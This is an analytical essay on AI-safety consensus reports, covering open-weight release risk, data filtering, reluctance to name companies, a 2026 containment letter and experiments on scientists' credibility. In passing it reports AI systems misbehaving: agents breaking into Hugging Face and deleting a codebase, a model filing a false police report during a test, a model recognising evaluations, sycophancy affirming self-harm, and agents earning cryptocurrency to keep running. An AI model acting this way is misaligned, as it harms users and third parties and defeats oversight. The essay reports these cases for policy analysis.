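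Kapoor and colleagues did consider the marginal risk low in some cases, including the use of AI to find security holes in software. By 2026, new models had greatly increased the number of holes found in some critical programs. This doesn't show that they were wrong about the models of early 2024, and defenders can use the same ability to repair software. But they had also warned that the risk would change as models and defences improved, so a reassuring assessment from 2024 can't justify a release in 2026.

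The comparison also shifts with each release. In the 2025 International AI Safety Report, Bengio compares this to a frog that stays in slowly heating water. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of a mass-casualty attack by 10% relative to the models already available. A regulator who judges each release separately might approve all of them, but after 20 releases the risk would be 6.7 times its starting level (1.1^20). A regulator who had ruled at the outset that the total risk must not double would have refused the eighth release.

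Because small increases in risk add up, the 2025 report says companies or regulators must set a stable threshold for tolerable risk before they analyse marginal risk, but it does not propose one. Better defences could offset some of the increase, so the risk need not rise with every release. The 2026 edition's chapter on open-weight models repeats the warning that small increases add up but leaves out the instruction to set a threshold first.

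### Holding back the most capable models

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that open-source software has usually done more good than harm. But they argue that some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future could pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They say developers should not publish the weights of such models, "at least not initially".

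Publishing more information favours defenders less reliably with AI models than with ordinary software. When outsiders find a flaw in an open-source browser, its developers can repair it and send users an update within days. If outsiders find that an open model can help design a dangerous virus, updating the model doesn't remove the old copies, and people can't be made immune to the virus as quickly as a browser can be patched.

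Developers can provide some of the benefits of openness without immediately releasing the weights to everyone. They can give auditors and selected researchers full access, or release a model in stages to progressively larger groups. OpenAI staged its release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. But a staged release protects the public only until the final stage, which nobody can reverse. With selected access, the company chooses who may examine its product and can exclude its critics.

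A simple calculation shows how irreversibility and marginal risk fit together. Suppose a developer can wait a year and will then know whether its model is dangerous. Let q be the probability that it is, H the additional harm that immediate publication would cause in that case, and b the benefit lost through the delay if the model turns out to be harmless. Waiting is better if

qH > (1 − q)b

If H is 200 times b, the developer should wait whenever q is above about 0.5%. If a rival will soon publish a similar model that would cause nine-tenths of the same harm anyway, H falls to 20 times b, and waiting is worthwhile only if q is above about 5%. The possibility of learning something favours delay because a developer can still publish later, but delay achieves less when others are about to publish.

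Any developer can excuse releasing its model's weights by saying that somebody else will publish a comparable model within months. If all developers reason this way, the prediction comes true. The excuse is weakest for the first developer to publish at a new level of capability, because its release changes what is available to everyone.

### Monitoring and its results

In October 2023, a US executive order instructed the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the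 risks became serious enough.

This position was conditional, and unlike the halt clause in the *Science* paper, it assigned someone to check the condition. But it depended on the government's continued interest. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and six months later his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open models.

Open models have since moved closer to the leading closed ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. Alibaba's Qwen models also came close to the leaders, and in August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

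Estimates of the remaining gap between open models and the best closed ones vary. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, puts it at less than a year on prominent tests. It also includes a chart from the research group Epoch AI that combines 39 tests into one index and shows a gap of roughly a year. The Singapore contributors give a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, an open model three months behind the best closed model can handle tasks about 60% as long, and one twelve months behind can handle tasks one-eighth as long. These estimates measure general ability, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

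The gap also gives society 3 to 12 months of warning, which is long enough to patch many programs but too short to build a vaccine factory. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open models are at most 12 months behind, the first open counterparts should appear by the end of 2026. In July 2026 the Singapore contributors wrote that some developers were "on the cusp" of publishing such models.

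Evidence of misuse has also grown. The contributors write that open models play a part in many incidents and have made some abuse, such as sexual deepfakes, much easier. These cases show that people use open models in ways that most reputable companies block, but not how likely a mass-casualty attack is, because creating an image requires only a computer, while making a biological weapon also requires materials and practical skill.

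### Filtering the training data

The most promising safeguard for open models is to remove the most dangerous material from the data before training. A model that is only trained to refuse still contains dangerous knowledge, which users can recover fairly easily by retraining it. If the material was removed from the data, there is less for them to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. These filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing knowledge, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The Singapore contributors report that the best methods for making a finished model "unlearn" such knowledge withstand only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues found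 no loss in unrelated abilities, but Bengio and colleagues caution that filtering may also affect useful ones.

The experiment has important limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. They were also far smaller than the leading models, which might work out from general biology what the filter had removed. It is also unclear which abilities filtering can suppress. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses, but a model trained to write good software will probably also learn much of what it needs to attack software.

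Filtering also has to happen before training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model would have to repeat much of that expense to train a new one on filtered data. The advice can help with the next model, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to release the current one.

### When tests find a high risk

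Suppose a developer plans to publish a model and its tests indicate a high risk of biological misuse. If it kept the model closed, it could add filters, watch for suspicious requests and ban users, as other companies have done. An open release rules out most of these measures. The developer would learn from the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus that it should test a version retrained for harm, that it should have filtered its data, and that governments should strengthen their defences, but not whether to publish the model.

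Other readers can act without deciding whether weights should be released. A public funder can pay for research on tamper resistance whatever the rule on release. A health ministry should prepare for misuse either way, because a foreign developer may publish a dangerous model or thieves may steal one. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

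A regulator would get more help from the *Science* paper. If the law required a safety case, the developer could hardly make one for an open model rated high-risk for biological misuse. The regulator could therefore refuse permission to release the weights, provided the government had set a risk limit.

The scientists could reply that they had no consensus to report. The writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report included leading authors from both sides of the dispute, with Kapoor and Bommasani on one and Seger on the other. Some experts may also reject any restriction because it would leave a few companies in control of the most powerful models.

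But the published positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence of early 2024 insufficient and expected the risk to change. The NTIA opposed restrictions for the time being. Seger and colleagues wanted to hold back only some highly capable models, and perhaps only for a while. Someone could accept all three positions and support releasing nearly every model that existed in 2024, but oppose releasing one that gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act already makes a similar distinction by exempting open-source models from some duties unless they pose a "systemic risk".

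A policy of conditional release could build on this overlap. Before publishing weights, a developer would let outside testers try to retrain the model for harmful uses. If the retrained model gave novices substantially more help with a mass-casualty attack than the tools available on a fixed date, the developer would keep the weights private and offer researchers supervised access. A named public body would review the decision every six months and allow publication once defences had improved enough. Comparing against a fixed date would prevent the slow accumulation of risk that Bengio described, and the reviews would keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent through neglect.

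OpenAI did something similar before it published its open-weight models in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They found that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level, and that it added little to what other open models could do. The company then published the weights. OpenAI set the threshold and judged the result itself, but the case shows that a developer can apply such a condition in practice. The Singapore Consensus reports that tests of this kind remain uncommon.

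The scientists would still have to agree on what counts as "substantially more help", and they would need a larger safety margin than for a closed model. A company can retest a closed model whenever someone invents a better way to train it or connects it to new tools, and can withdraw it if the result is bad. Tests done before an open model is released have to allow for improvements that users will make years later.

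National law also applies only to developers within a country's jurisdiction, while published weights are immediately available abroad. A joint statement by scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere would not be binding, but it would still be useful because governments could write its test into their own laws. The Singapore contributors, some of whom work for companies that publish weights, already describe managing the risks of open models as an area of mutual interest.

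## Which companies are responsible

Companies decide whether to pause a project or publish a model's weights, but the scientists' joint documents mostly refer to "developers" and "companies" and seldom name specific ones. When they do link a named company to a problem, it is usually one the company itself has disclosed.

### Names in the notes

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues write that "companies are engaged in a race" to create AI systems that match or exceed people in most cognitive work. The companies are named only in the references for that sentence, which cite the "About" pages of DeepMind and OpenAI, where each describes its aims. Those pages can show that the two companies share a goal, but they are weak evidence of a race, because a company is unlikely to write there that it is hurrying to beat a rival.

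The claim that "tech companies" have the cash for training runs up to 1,000 times larger also names no company, but its supporting note relies on the reserves of one, Google's parent Alphabet, which held $113.8 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of 2022. For comparison, the note cites an estimate of $50 million for training GPT-4 and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the whole process cost more than $100 million. A thousandfold increase would cost $50 billion on the first figure and over $100 billion on the second. Alphabet could have paid either sum, though the second only just. The note does not show that OpenAI, which relied on outside investors, could have paid even the first.

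The recommendations are equally general. Bengio and colleagues address the one-third spending demand to "major tech companies" and the call for if-then commitments to "major AI companies", without defining either group. Co-author Shai Shalev-Shwartz is chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Mobileye does a great deal of AI research, but it is unclear whether the one-third demand applies to it.

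"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also calls for regulators to use the "best-in-class" commitments as a basis for standards that apply to every company. A regulator would first have to compare the companies' commitments and decide whose were best. The paper's authors were well placed to do this, but few companies had published such commitments by May 2024, so there was little to compare.

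### Named after disclosure

The second edition of the Singapore Consensus names companies more often. It calls Anthropic "a leading model developer" that reported in detail how attackers had misused its model for largely automated cyberattacks. It also says that OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch excessive sycophancy, or agreement with users, in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. It cites each company as the source for the statement about that company.

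| Problem described in the 2026 Singapore Consensus | Who is named | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of Claude for cyberattacks | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Tests that missed sycophancy in GPT-4o | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Signs that Claude 4.6 recognised when it was being tested | The model and its tester, Apollo Research | Anthropic |
| Lack of effective safeguards against sexualised fake images | "Some commercial providers" | None |
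| Safety frameworks revised after AI systems crossed risk thresholds | "Some AI companies" | None |
| An AI agent that deleted a software company's codebase | Nobody | An article from 2025 |
| Security problems with OpenClaw agents | OpenClaw | Outside researchers |

Three projects are exceptions to the pattern: OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents; Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents; and Conway, a project whose agents can earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The contributors name all three as sources of concern without relying on a confession. None of the three is among the companies that train the leading models.

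The companion volume on AI agents names many more companies, nearly all as examples of good practice. Bengio and colleagues cite Google on logging what agents do, Tencent on isolating agents from each other, and Huawei on making sure users can always shut an agent down. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own documentation, which shows what a company has built or promised but seldom whether the measure works or the company always uses it.

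The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives some of its main findings about company conduct as numbers, such as its count of 12 companies with new or updated safety frameworks. The count shows roughly how common the practice is. To find out which large developers have no framework, a reader needs the list of those 12 and a list of the companies that ought to have one.

Relying on disclosure can also mislead. Suppose one company has ten serious incidents and reports eight, while another has twenty and reports two. A reader who counted the incidents in a consensus document would conclude that the first company was four times as dangerous, although it had half as many incidents. A company that noticed this would have a reason to report less.

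The omissions matter most where the scientists come close to assigning blame. Bengio and colleagues write that many recent incidents "have been preventable with existing methods", and they call for stronger "accountability mechanisms". If an incident was preventable, somebody failed to take a known precaution, but the scientists usually don't say who.

### Reasons for restraint

Recommendations written in general terms stay applicable longer than ones addressed to named companies. If the *Science* paper had named the leading developers of May 2024 in its demands, it would probably have left out DeepSeek, which became widely known only in January 2025. This reason for omitting names doesn't apply to statements about past events. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and that will remain true however the industry changes.

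Outsiders also struggle to check what happens inside a company. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they collected, weeks after joining a voluntary programme to admit such evaluators. Governments can also restrict access. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the Trump administration blocked American AI companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models until October 2026.

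Sometimes a company doesn't know what its own model has done. Tamindir also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police during a test, and that the company took two months to notice. A panel that compared companies by number of incidents would partly be measuring how carefully each company looks for them.

In January 2026 the British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. The Singapore contributors do not say whether Grok was one of the services they meant. They could have cited a public investigation like this one, and said that it was unfinished, without claiming to know more than the regulator.

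Legal risk is another reason for caution. In 2008 the British Chiropractic Association sued the science writer Simon Singh for libel over a newspaper article about its claims to treat childhood illnesses. Singh spent two years defending himself before the association dropped the case in 2010. England has since given special protection to peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals, but a report published by a government or a conference may not qualify. "Anthropic reported that attackers misused its model" is much safer than "this provider has inadequate safeguards", because Anthropic can hardly dispute its own report. Legal risk could explain much of the pattern in the Singapore Consensus, although there is no public evidence that legal advice shaped the text.

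Finally, the scientists need the companies' cooperation. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The contributor list shows nobody from xAI, though some affiliations are blank. In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues disclose that some of them also had company ties: Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan joined it after the paper was written, and Gillian Hadfield advised OpenAI until 2023.

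These affiliations don't show why company names are missing. An OpenAI employee contributed to the Singapore document, which still discusses OpenAI's failed evaluations. Company staff know things that academics don't, including how companies run their tests. If they left because a document had criticised their employer, the next edition might be bolder but less well informed.

### A report card with names

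The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index names individual companies. The institute collects evidence on leading AI companies and has independent experts give them school-style grades. The newest edition dates from summer 2026, according to the institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026). The method is easiest to follow in the December 2025 edition, which covered eight companies.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas:

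- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety, meaning plans for keeping control of systems as capable as people or more so
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

Most of the evidence was public, and the institute also sent each company a questionnaire. Eight reviewers then graded every company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, xAI, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D in existential safety.

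Not every company completed the questionnaire. When Reuters asked for comment, Google DeepMind said it would continue to innovate on safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", and xAI sent what appeared to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies". In these replies, neither company identified an error in the grades.

Bengio, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, who all helped write the *Science* paper, were on the seven-member panel for the first edition in December 2024. The paper had named no company in its demands, but seven months later the four helped give Anthropic a C and Meta an F. They were evidently willing to judge companies in public when the format required it and fewer colleagues had to agree.

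The grades have serious limits. Each is an average, so readers may not be able to tell a company with good whistleblower rules and poor safeguards from one with the opposite record. Companies that publish a lot give reviewers more to credit, while missing information can count against the others. The institute's campaign against superintelligence also lets companies dismiss it as an opponent. Grades also go out of date, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face seven months after the company received its C+.

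Still, readers can disagree with specific parts of the index. Someone who thinks existential safety should count for more can look only at the grades in that area, which isn't possible when a document refers only to "some commercial providers".

### The containment letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and hundreds of other scientists published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* counts 463 signatories from 34 countries and quotes their demands at length.

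First, organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems". At the start, they should keep the models air-gapped (cut off from the internet and other outside networks) by default. Second, governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise safe ways of giving the models more access and record containment failures. Third, organisations must report to that body any security incidents these failures cause, and it would eventually make them public.

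This position is firmer than anything on containment in the consensus documents. The signatories say what should happen, who should do it and when it should start. The default is also cautious, because a model stays offline until there is a standard for connecting it. But the demands that dpa-AFX quotes don't specify how good at hacking a model must be to count as "cyber-capable". On a broad reading, the term would cover many models that can find a bug in a program, and air-gapping all of them would end most online AI services.

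The signatories refer to the companies responsible as "multiple organizations" that "have disclosed high-profile security failures". The passages quoted in press reports contain no company names. The reporters add that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and that Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported hacking incidents of their own. Lowyat.NET, in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, quotes the signatories as describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", again without naming a company.

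*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, in The News International, reports that the letter mentions the voluntary commitments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This may be a misreading, because CNA presents the companies' voluntary accord with the White House as background to the letter. Even if the letter does mention the commitments, that would not be a judgement that the companies had broken them.

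An open letter can name companies more easily than a consensus document, because signing is voluntary and it needs no company data. Naming them here would have added little, since the companies had already admitted to the incidents and the press had covered them for months. It might also have discouraged some people from signing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and CNA reports that he blames recent incidents mainly on engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, as their remark about lapses shows.

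The scientists' third demand would do more than naming a few companies in the letter could. If companies had to report every containment failure, the public record would include more than what they chose to disclose. The new body, rather than the scientists, would publish the names, and it would have the power to ask questions and correct mistakes.

### The country groups of 2014

Climate scientists have had a similar dispute over countries. The IPCC's 2014 report on reducing emissions grouped countries by income, using the World Bank's categories. Its draft summary for policymakers showed, in text and figures, how each group's emissions had changed. Emissions had risen especially fast in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China.

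Governments approve such summaries line by line. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, several developing countries objected to the income groups. The 1992 United Nations climate convention divided countries differently and put the main duty to cut emissions on the richer ones. A new division by income, endorsed by scientists, might have strengthened demands on emerging economies in the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. The governments removed the figures and text on income groups from the summary, but the data stayed in the full report and its technical summary, which governments do not edit line by line.

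IPCC authors drew different lessons. In *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi called for better research on how to group countries. In *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha stressed that any grouping has political consequences, even if the numbers are correct.

The draft figures only grouped countries, without ranking them individually, but that was enough to start the dispute. A table of AI companies would single out its subjects far more directly. Choosing its columns would also be a political decision, because listing published safety policies would favor companies with large policy departments, and listing reported incidents would favor companies that report few of them.

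AI companies can only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, so they lack the power that governments had in Berlin. The IPCC's two levels would suit such a report. The summary could stay general, while an annex could list every company above a certain size, with answers to the same few factual questions about each, such as whether it has published a safety framework and whether outsiders tested its latest model before release. Companies could correct errors before publication, and unanswered questions would be marked "not disclosed".

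### Who needs the names

Lawmakers can usually write rules without naming companies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That rule treats competitors alike and covers companies that did not exist when the law passed. Enforcing it does require naming a company, but a regulator should identify that company through its own investigation, in which the company can see the evidence and appeal. A fine based on a sentence in a scientists' report would be unfair, and a court would probably overturn it.

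Suppose a school authority is choosing between three bidders to supply an image generator. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that some commercial providers lack effective safeguards against sexualised images, but this doesn't tell the authority whether any of its bidders do. The authority could require each bidder to pass the same test, and the contributors' research on evaluations would help it design one. This would be better than relying on a name in a yearly report, because providers can change their safeguards within weeks. A small authority that can't afford its own tests would still need somebody else to publish results for each product.

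Investors also need companies to be named, because they buy shares in particular ones. A pension fund that wants to avoid badly run AI developers must compare their safety records, which the developers have an interest in presenting well. The AI Safety Index is a starting point, but its grades for separate areas are more useful to a fund than the overall grade. The fund can also ask a company directly for missing information, and large shareholders have some power to insist on getting it.

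An engineer choosing between job offers has less power and may need the information more. She will want to know whether a company lets staff raise safety concerns, whether managers have ever delayed a product because of them, and what happened to people who complained. Former employees can tell her some of this, and the index grades companies on governance. A consensus document could hardly cover these questions fairly for every company, because much of the evidence is confidential or rests on one person's account.

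Most of these decisions need a source that is updated more than once a year and can investigate individual cases. The scientists' documents are better suited to setting out the tests that buyers and investors should apply, along with basic public facts that can be checked the same way for every company. Those facts should include unflattering ones, whether or not the company disclosed them first.

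## Whether taking a position costs scientists trust

Scientists who name a company, call for a pause or publish a probability may lose some of the public's trust. Readers who see them as campaigners might also stop believing them about the facts. This worry is the most common practical argument for staying silent, and researchers have tested it in experiments, though mostly with climate scientists.

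"Taking a position" can mean endorsing a party or candidate, endorsing a policy, or stating an estimate of a risk. An astronomer can give the odds of an asteroid impact without saying what anyone should do about it, or call for a space agency to deflect the asteroid without saying whom to vote for. Evidence that one of these acts reduces trust in scientists may have little bearing on whether the others do.

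### Endorsing a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment on policy advocacy in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Each participant read a short biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the mildest version, he reported a recent finding, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In others, he weighed several policies, urged action without naming any, or argued for a specific measure. Participants then rated his competence, integrity and goodwill, and the credibility of scientists in general.

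Wilson's credibility did not fall when he called for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the drop as slight. One of the researchers says in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

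The experiment covered one topic and one man, in a post that readers could easily have ignored. It was also too small to reliably detect a modest loss of trust. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 206 people read each version. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread around the average). The results are good evidence against a collapse in credibility, but a loss of 0.14 standard deviations could easily have gone unnoticed.

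In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues tested whether controversy explained the nuclear result. In late 2015 they showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by the same fictional Dr Wilson. One version only described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The other versions also called for a new law, either uncontroversial or controversial. For flu, the uncontroversial law required hand-washing signs in restaurants and public buildings, and the controversial one required every American to get a yearly flu shot.

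The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on a scale from 1 to 8, compared with the version that made no proposal.

| Topic | Uncontroversial law | Controversial law |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Four of these differences are statistically significant: both results for severe weather, the uncontroversial climate law, and compulsory flu shots. Recommending something raised Wilson's credibility in three of these cases and lowered it in one. The loss was noticeable but not ruinous, at about 0.27 standard deviations.

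Controversy is only part of the explanation. Participants rated the controversial climate law 3.51 for controversy on a five-point scale, close to the 3.64 for compulsory flu shots, yet taking a position on it left Wilson's credibility unchanged. It may have mattered more that compulsory shots would impose something on readers' own bodies, but the experiment didn't test this. A programming error also gave the credibility scale eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, which made the ratings less precise, although it affected every version of the article.

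*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment in which 996 adults read a text by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which he urged everyone to get rid of their tiles. Readers of the second version found him more credible overall, mainly because they thought he cared more about society, but they were no more likely to feel called to action.

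Garden tiles are a much less divisive subject than a halt to AI development would be. The professor who took a position also said that he had removed his own tiles, and he acknowledged scientific uncertainty, so readers may have liked his openness rather than his recommendation.

### Endorsing a candidate

The strongest evidence that taking a position can damage trust comes from a study of the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an online experiment, run in the summer of 2021 with 4,260 Americans, on the effect of learning about the endorsement. Zhang showed half of them a summary of the endorsement and the other half a message about the journal's new visual design. His analysis covers the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

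| Outcome | Effect on Trump supporters | Effect on Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| Trust that *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust that US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The effects are in standard deviations, and the loss of trust among Trump supporters is very large for a single short message. Zhang also offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, from a choice of sources. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the visual design asked for the article from *Nature*, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion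 of either candidate.

The experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement measured its effects on trust immediately, so they may have faded within days. The real damage was probably smaller than the experiment found, because people who never heard of the endorsement couldn't have lost trust over it. *Nature* is also so prominent that people may take it to represent science as a whole, and they would be less likely to see a lesser-known panel that way.

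The effects of the endorsement and of policy advocacy also differ less than they first appear to. Averaged over both groups of voters, the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly as much as advocating compulsory flu shots reduced trust in Dr Wilson. The comparison is loose because one figure concerns a journal and the other a person. But it suggests that the endorsement did most of its harm by dividing voters, and that advocating an unpopular policy can do similar harm on average.

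Expectations also affected trust. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced trust two to three times as much in those who had thought it very unlikely as in those who had felt sure it would happen. Beall and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment on climate scientists, in which a persuasive message raised trust among readers who had been led to expect persuasion and lowered it among those who expected only information.

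The International AI Safety Report could lose trust by taking a position, because its writers promise at the outset not to recommend policies. Readers who believed the promise would have reason to feel misled if they found a call for a pause in a later chapter. The 25 scientists who wrote the *Science* paper risked less, since they presented their text as a set of proposals. A panel that wanted to make a recommendation could reduce the surprise by announcing its new role in advance or by publishing the recommendation separately.

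### What people say they want

In surveys, most people don't seem to object to scientists taking positions on policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. 23% of respondents disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and 21% disagreed that they should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter chose the midpoint on such questions, and roughly half were in favour.

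But someone who answers a general question has to imagine the policy, and will often imagine one they like. A person can want scientists to advocate for policies and still be angry when they advocate compulsory flu shots. Cologna and colleagues recognise this problem and call for research on whether answers change when a question names a policy or a scientific field. Their survey did not ask about AI.

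In an earlier study by Cologna and others, which van Sebille and colleagues summarise, 74% of people in the United States and 70% in Germany said that climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. Yet advocacy made a hypothetical scientist seem less objective, though no less honest or trustworthy. A campaigner can accept seeming less objective, but it is a bigger problem for a panel whose main claim on a government's attention is that it summarises the research impartially.

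Survey answers also depend on how researchers describe the scientists' role. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 81% of German respondents in April 2020 agreed that political decisions about the coronavirus should be based on science. They were more divided on whether scientists should get involved in politics themselves. A minister could cite the first result to support a panel that reports evidence, and the second to object when the same panel calls for a law.

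*Values in environmental research* reports two experiments which suggest that scientists who acknowledge their values may lose credibility with the public. The experiments also provided some evidence that the reaction depended on whether readers shared those values and on whether the scientist was assessing the evidence or recommending a policy. A survey that asks about scientists in general averages over these differences.

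### Warnings about AI

Few of these findings concern AI, and the research on AI warnings mostly measures worry rather than trust. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, Fabrizio Gilardi and Emma Hoes showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, stressed its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that warnings of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the objection that such warnings distract the public from problems like bias and fraud, but it doesn't show whether they changed how much readers trusted the scientists.

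*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a smaller study of a much stronger message. In March 2026, people at Harvard attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. Before and after the event, 89 of them estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs.

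So a firm warning can change newcomers' views a lot in one evening. But the attendees had chosen to come, and most were already worried, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The study describes no comparison group that heard a more cautious talk. Some attendees may also have given higher figures because they had just spent the evening on the subject.

Neither study separates the effect of commitment from the effect of general alarm. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same dangers to everyone and vary only how definite the scientists were about the probability, the date or the remedy. Gilardi and Hoes varied the topics of the headlines, and all the participants in the Harvard study attended the same event.

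*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) gives an indirect clue from a survey of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers. The voters rated existential risks from AI as more likely than the researchers did, and more of them wanted development to slow down or pause. The researchers were a small minority of the 8,000 the team contacted, so they may not represent their field. The survey was also not an experiment and did not measure how people react to advice.

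If voters still hold these views, many of them would already agree with a call to slow down, which was not true of compulsory flu shots. A published probability might even reassure voters who assume that experts consider catastrophe likely, for example if half of a panel put the risk below 5%. People who defend silence as a way to avoid panic seldom consider this.

### Where the evidence leaves each silence

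Zhang's result doesn't directly apply to any of the five issues on which the documents decline to take a position, because none of them concerns a party or candidate. The closest evidence for each follows.

| Missing commitment | Kind of statement | Closest experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | Risk estimate | Numerical ranges for measured quantities reduced trust only slightly |
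| Date for dangerous systems | Risk estimate | No close equivalent |
| Immediate pause | Policy | Credibility fell for nuclear power and compulsory flu shots, and held or rose for other proposals |
| Rule on releasing weights | Policy | The same experiments |
| Judgement on a named company | None of the three | No close equivalent |

This defence is weakest when documents decline to give a probability of catastrophe. In the experiments on advocacy, the neutral comparison is a scientist who describes a danger without recommending anything, and most people rate him as credible. Those descriptions did not include a probability of human extinction, so giving one could still reduce trust, but nobody has shown that it does. A panel that publishes the range of its members' estimates also takes less of a position than an individual who gives a single figure.

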